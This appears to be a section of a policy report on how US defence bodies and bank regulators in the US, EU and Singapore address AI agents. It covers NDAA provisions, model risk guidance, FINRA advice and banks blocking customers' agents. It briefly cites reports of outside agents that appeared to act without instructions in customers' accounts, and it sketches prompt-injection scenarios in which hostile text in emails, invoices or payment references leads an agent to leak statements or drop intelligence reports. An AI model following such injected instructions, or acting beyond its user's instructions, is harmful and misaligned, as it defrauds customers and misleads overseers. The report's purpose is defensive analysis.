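By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues found that the summer drafts contained provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department and on using agents at scale. A duty to report incidents would be especially useful for prompt injection, because so little is known about attacks on military systems.

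Section 234 of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in the bill text printed on 8 December, includes a pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems. Automated data security products typically identify where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who or what can access it. They could reveal that an agent has access to files it does not need, and removing that access would limit the damage from an injection, but they would not prevent the model from following injected instructions.

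A separate bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The bill concerns commercial frontier models already in use, which the 2026 act leaves largely to the slow timetable of section 1533.

### The argument over speed

The department's leaders argue that adopting AI slowly is more dangerous than adopting it quickly. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of delay outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The White House's AI plan states that the US must adopt AI aggressively to keep its military lead (Fortune, 2026). In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

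Officials also make the more practical argument that the department has lost experienced staff through a resignation programme, while the conflict with Iran has added to the work of those who stayed. According to DefenseScoop, Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, told a conference in April that an understaffed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress in about a week, and that it was the team's best in five years. He did not identify the report and doubted that the department would ever have firm measurements of all the time saved. Approved tools can also improve security if they keep staff from pasting military documents into public chatbots.

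Critics reply that the department is adding users, connections and stored data faster than it can protect them. Cody thinks the main danger is that people grow careless with a convenient everyday tool, and that training cannot prevent this across millions of users. He cites no breach of GenAI.mil, and his argument is mostly about people disclosing too much. It is still relevant to prompt injection, because an injected instruction can exploit any files and projects that users have left accessible to the model. Fortune also cites reporting from December 2025 that the department rolled out GenAI.mil hastily.

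The May 2026 guidance from six agencies, including the Department of Defense's own NSA, recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with access extended in stages. Much of the work on GenAI.mil is low-risk in the sense that a person reads what the model drafts. But controlled unclassified information is sensitive by definition, so even a low-risk task that uses it falls outside the recommendation. The department also offered Agent Designer to all 3 million personnel at once, which seems inconsistent with extending access in stages.

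Army plans depart further from the advice. The Army's cyber command has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, including network analysts, as Drew F. Lawrence reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Such teams defend military networks, which involves reading material that attackers have written, such as suspicious emails and files. Mapping out a team does not mean the command has deployed it, and agents that only recommend actions would carry much less risk than agents that can disconnect computers or change firewall rules.

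A shortage of computing power may affect which safeguards the department can run. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because there is not enough capacity to run it. Controls that use a second model to check each step would need more computing power. Restricting an agent to a short list of sources and preventing it from sending anything require almost none, and the department could apply both to new agents by default.

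## Financial supervision and bank policy

A US bank can generally start using a language model without asking a regulator first. Supervisors instead examine the bank and hold its managers responsible for what its systems do. Since 2011, banks have controlled their statistical models through model risk management. In April 2026, US regulators rewrote their model risk guidance and excluded language models from it.

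### How model risk management works

A typical model in this sense is a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The bank loses money if the estimate is wrong or if staff use the formula for loans it was not meant for. Model risk management is the work of finding such errors before they cause losses.

The bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand the risks of each. It validates a model by examining its design and data, normally before anyone relies on it, and by comparing its estimates with real outcomes. If a model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank has to adjust it or stop using it. Experts who did not build the model and have enough standing in the bank to force changes also review it independently, which regulators call "effective challenge". The bank continues to monitor models after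 launch because customers and markets change.

An inventory would help against prompt injection if it recorded which assistants read text from outsiders. Comparing outputs with outcomes would help much less. If an assistant read last year's 10,000 invoices correctly but none contained hostile text, that record is no evidence of how it would handle the tampered Harland invoice. Default models are applied to borrowers who mostly resemble earlier borrowers, whereas an attacker looks for the input on which the model fails. Validators would have to add adaptive attacks to their tests, and the independent experts would need the authority to delay a launch over the results.

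### What changed on 17 April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the new guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve published it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026, SR 26-2), and the OCC published it as *Model Risk Management* (2026, Bulletin 2026-13). The guidance replaces the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

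The four practices remain, but banks have more freedom in how they apply them. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and want banks to match their effort to each model's importance. A bank that departs from the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. A filter that scores text for signs of an injection attack is probably a covered model, since it uses statistics to produce a number. The assistant it protects is not covered, and neither is a fixed payment limit in ordinary software. A bank could therefore validate the filter carefully but have no model guidance to follow for the assistant, which reads the hostile text.

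The exclusion is defensible, because the previous guidance lasted fifteen years and detailed rules for agents written in April might have been out of date by December. It still leaves banks with practical questions. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, raises the issues of inventorying an agent's tools, logging prompts and deciding who is accountable for an agent's actions.

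### Duties that still bind a bank

Under the same footnote, banks should use their general risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance omits. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic tools are not exempt from supervision. Regulators can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

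Several binding rules apply whatever technology a bank uses. Federal information security standards require a bank to protect customers' data and regularly test its key controls. Consumer law limits what customers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. Anti-money-laundering and record-retention duties also apply. A bank must also tell its regulator about a serious security incident within 36 hours. In *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, Pape (2026) contrasts this rule with the regulators' own unenforceable promise to report their breaches to banks within 72 hours.

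A bank that buys the assistant from a supplier keeps these duties. In September 2026, the agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers with a less prescriptive version. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The comment period closed on 16 November.

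### What has followed since April

The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still only planned in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there was no sign of it by early December. Most of the activity has been in examinations. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI during routine visits, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

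The most relevant document is a framework that the OCC (2026) gave its examiners on 4 November, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. Its sixteen components range from permitted use to internal audit. The main idea is that controls should increase with the damage an agent could do. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

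That is a sensible basis for dealing with injection, since it depends on an agent's powers rather than a guess about how well the model resists. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the factors a bank may weigh include the effect on customers, autonomy and the scope of permissions. A bank that considered only permissions would classify an assistant like bunq's too low, because the assistant could do harm without the power to move money.

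The framework also suggests that banks treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, and plan for outside agents that arrive through the bank's own channels. None of this is compulsory. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC told banks they need not use the document to assess themselves. Banks will probably still read it to find out what examiners may ask.

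Examiners' power to act on the answers is in dispute. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue formal criticism, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that regulators have still been paying more attention to AI.

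### Brokers and their vendors

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, applies its existing rules on supervision, communications and records to AI. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, added a section on generative AI. FINRA suggests that firms test a system for accuracy, reliability and privacy before using it, then log prompts, outputs and the model version used. For agents, it asks firms to consider how to monitor their access to data, where a person must step in, and how to track and restrict their actions. The report creates no new legal duties. Based on its publication date, the next one is probably due soon.

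FINRA's March 2026 resource on prompt injection covers similar topics for that one threat: testing, human checkpoints, narrow permissions and the risk from vendors. Suppose a broker's AI assistant reads clients' emails and prepares trades. Narrow permissions would stop it from placing the trades, and at a human checkpoint an employee would check each order against the client's actual instructions. Testers would send the assistant emails containing hostile text and check what it prepared.

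Most of FINRA's member firms are small, with 150 or fewer registered representatives, and few of them could carry out that last step well. A small firm usually buys its assistant as a finished product. It cannot retrain the model, may not see the system prompt or the full logs, and has little power to negotiate special terms. Its protection therefore depends largely on controls the vendor chose and can change. The firm can still ask the vendor which attacks it tested, how many attempts it made, and whether it will give notice before changing the model. It can also switch off features it doesn't need without help from the vendor's engineers.

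### The Treasury partnership's framework

In February 2026, the US Treasury released a risk management framework for AI in financial services, developed jointly by regulators and financial firms. It adapts NIST's general framework for AI risk into about 230 control objectives. Each firm first completes a questionnaire that places it at one of four stages of AI adoption, so a firm trying out a chatbot has fewer objectives to meet than one that uses AI throughout its business.

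The framework is voluntary, but it gives banks, vendors and examiners a common list of control objectives, which is useful because the April guidance left a gap. Each objective describes a result, such as restricting who can use a system, and leaves the method to the firm. Two banks could so meet the same objective with very different defences against injection, and an examiner would need test results to tell which was safer.

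### The EU and Singapore

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Unlike the US model guidance, it is binding law, and it covers language models just as it covers any other technology. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issues short binding notices and longer guidelines, and it takes the guidelines into account when judging how well a firm manages risk.

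| | US banks | EU under DORA | Singapore banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Regular tests of key controls, at a frequency based on the bank's own risk assessment | Yearly tests of systems behind critical or important functions; simulated attacks on live systems at least every three years for firms that authorities select | Guidelines call for yearly penetration tests of systems open to the internet |
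| First report of a serious incident | Within 36 hours of determining that it occurred | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 1 hour of discovery |
| Later reports | No fixed schedule in the 36-hour rule | Update within 72 hours of the first report; final report about a month later | Analysis of cause and effect within 14 days |
| Third parties | The bank stays responsible; guidance under revision | Required contract terms, a register of suppliers, and direct EU oversight of critical ones | The bank stays responsible; binding rules on outsourcing |

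DORA's simulated attacks come closest to the adaptive tests needed for prompt injection, because the testers imitate real attackers and adjust to what they find. But they concentrate on critical or important functions, and a bank might not classify a transaction summariser as one. A test every three years would also miss many model changes.

Fast reporting helps only if the bank recognises an incident. MAS's one-hour rule covers a malfunction or security breach with a severe and widespread effect on operations or a material effect on customer service, so a false message that reached three customers might not qualify. DORA's criteria for a major incident include malicious, unauthorised access to systems. Prompt injection does not fit this criterion well because the assistant uses access that the bank gave it, though a cautious bank would report the attack anyway.

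The EU has the most extensive oversight of suppliers. In November 2025, its authorities named 19 critical technology providers for direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through one of these cloud providers gets some indirect benefit, but overseeing the provider does not test whether the model follows malicious instructions hidden in a payment reference.

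MAS has been more willing than the US agencies to write guidance for the newest systems. In November 2025, it proposed guidelines on AI risk that expressly cover generative AI and agents. These would include an AI inventory, an assessment of each use and controls from development to retirement. *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's supervisor OSFI, also addresses agents directly and warns about excessive permissions and shared or inherited credentials.

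### The dispute over customers' own agents

All of these rules concern systems that a bank chooses, but during 2026 customers began using their own AI agents. On 22 September, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report on shopping by AI agents. The six banks warned that agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of privacy, for example by asking customers for card details and typing them into websites. They wanted agents to disclose their involvement in a transaction and customers' data to be better protected. The banks also said that customers were enthusiastic about such shopping and that they themselves were keen to make it possible, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

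Some banks announced stricter policies in October. Citi said it does not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments they authorise. It also said a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents too, as Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. It already blocks some services through which customers share their passwords, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

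Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, then reported that major banks had detected unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had supplied the password, which breaks most banks' terms. Some agents had telephoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the detections. Sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents, but the bank denied having seen any "rogue" ones on its platforms. Mills describes no prompt injection and no customer who lost money.

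The banks' security argument is sound even without such a case. A correct password does not show whether an agent is following the customer's wishes or instructions from a hostile web page. Liability is also unclear. Under US rules, a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the password to the person who made it, even if that person exceeded the customer's instructions. This applies until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. But an agent is not a person, and a fraudster who hijacks one never obtains the password. The bank could argue that the customer had accepted the risk, while the customer could argue that a thief had initiated the payment.

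Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle cash to an account that pays between 3.3% and 5% a year, while the average US current account pays 0.1%, according to 金融界's *花旗、美国银行限制AI代理访问客户账户* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% would cost them roughly $47 billion a year. Banks themselves have raised this worry with regulators, so customers have grounds to ask whether each restriction is needed for security.

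The case for letting agents access accounts is strongest for people who lack the time to compare accounts or who struggle with a banking website. US law gives consumers a right to their own financial data and defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for them, but that right does not settle whether an agent may make payments. Blocking agents completely may weaken security if customers respond by sharing passwords with tools that are better at passing for human.

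Most banks are moving towards read-only access, which they already give to budgeting apps. An agent with this access cannot make a payment through the bank, but it can read a payment reference written by a stranger. If it can also send emails or browse the web, hostile text in that reference could make it send the customer's statement to an attacker, and the bank would see only an ordinary request for data. Banks could reduce this risk by letting customers share balances without payment descriptions. For payments, they could give the agent permission for a single payment, which the customer confirms in the bank's own app. The agent would then not need the customer's password.

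### Authorising a system or supervising a firm

The US military requires an official to accept a system's risk before use, while financial regulators supervise the firm that runs the system. The two approaches overlap because banks also validate models before launch and defence officials also monitor systems after approval, but the approaches reveal different faults.

Prior authorisation is better at catching a dangerous design before anyone suffers a loss. An assessor can ask why an assistant that reads outside email also has an open internet connection, and refuse approval until someone removes that connection. But the approval reflects the system as it was on one day, and an assessor who checks only the hosting will miss the risk of prompt injection even then.

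Supervision of the firm can cover changes made after an assistant is launched. A bank remains responsible when its supplier updates the model, and it can repair a flaw like bunq's without waiting for a new approval. Refunds and penalties also give it a financial reason to look for problems. However, a bank may launch a weak assistant without outside testing and discover a flaw only after a customer is defrauded. Examiners visit banks one at a time, so they could also miss a weakness in a model that dozens of banks rent. Direct oversight of suppliers, as in the EU, is one way to catch such weaknesses, provided it covers the models.

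Supervision after the event depends on someone noticing the harm. When an agent pays a fraudster, the real supplier eventually asks for its money, and the bank has a loss to investigate. But when injected text removes a report from an intelligence summary, no similar complaint reveals the omission. Armed forces therefore need testing before deployment more than banks do, and the tests have to include hostile documents. Banks face a similar problem when a model produces an opinion, such as a credit analyst's research summary, because a slanted assessment may look like an ordinary error of judgement for years.
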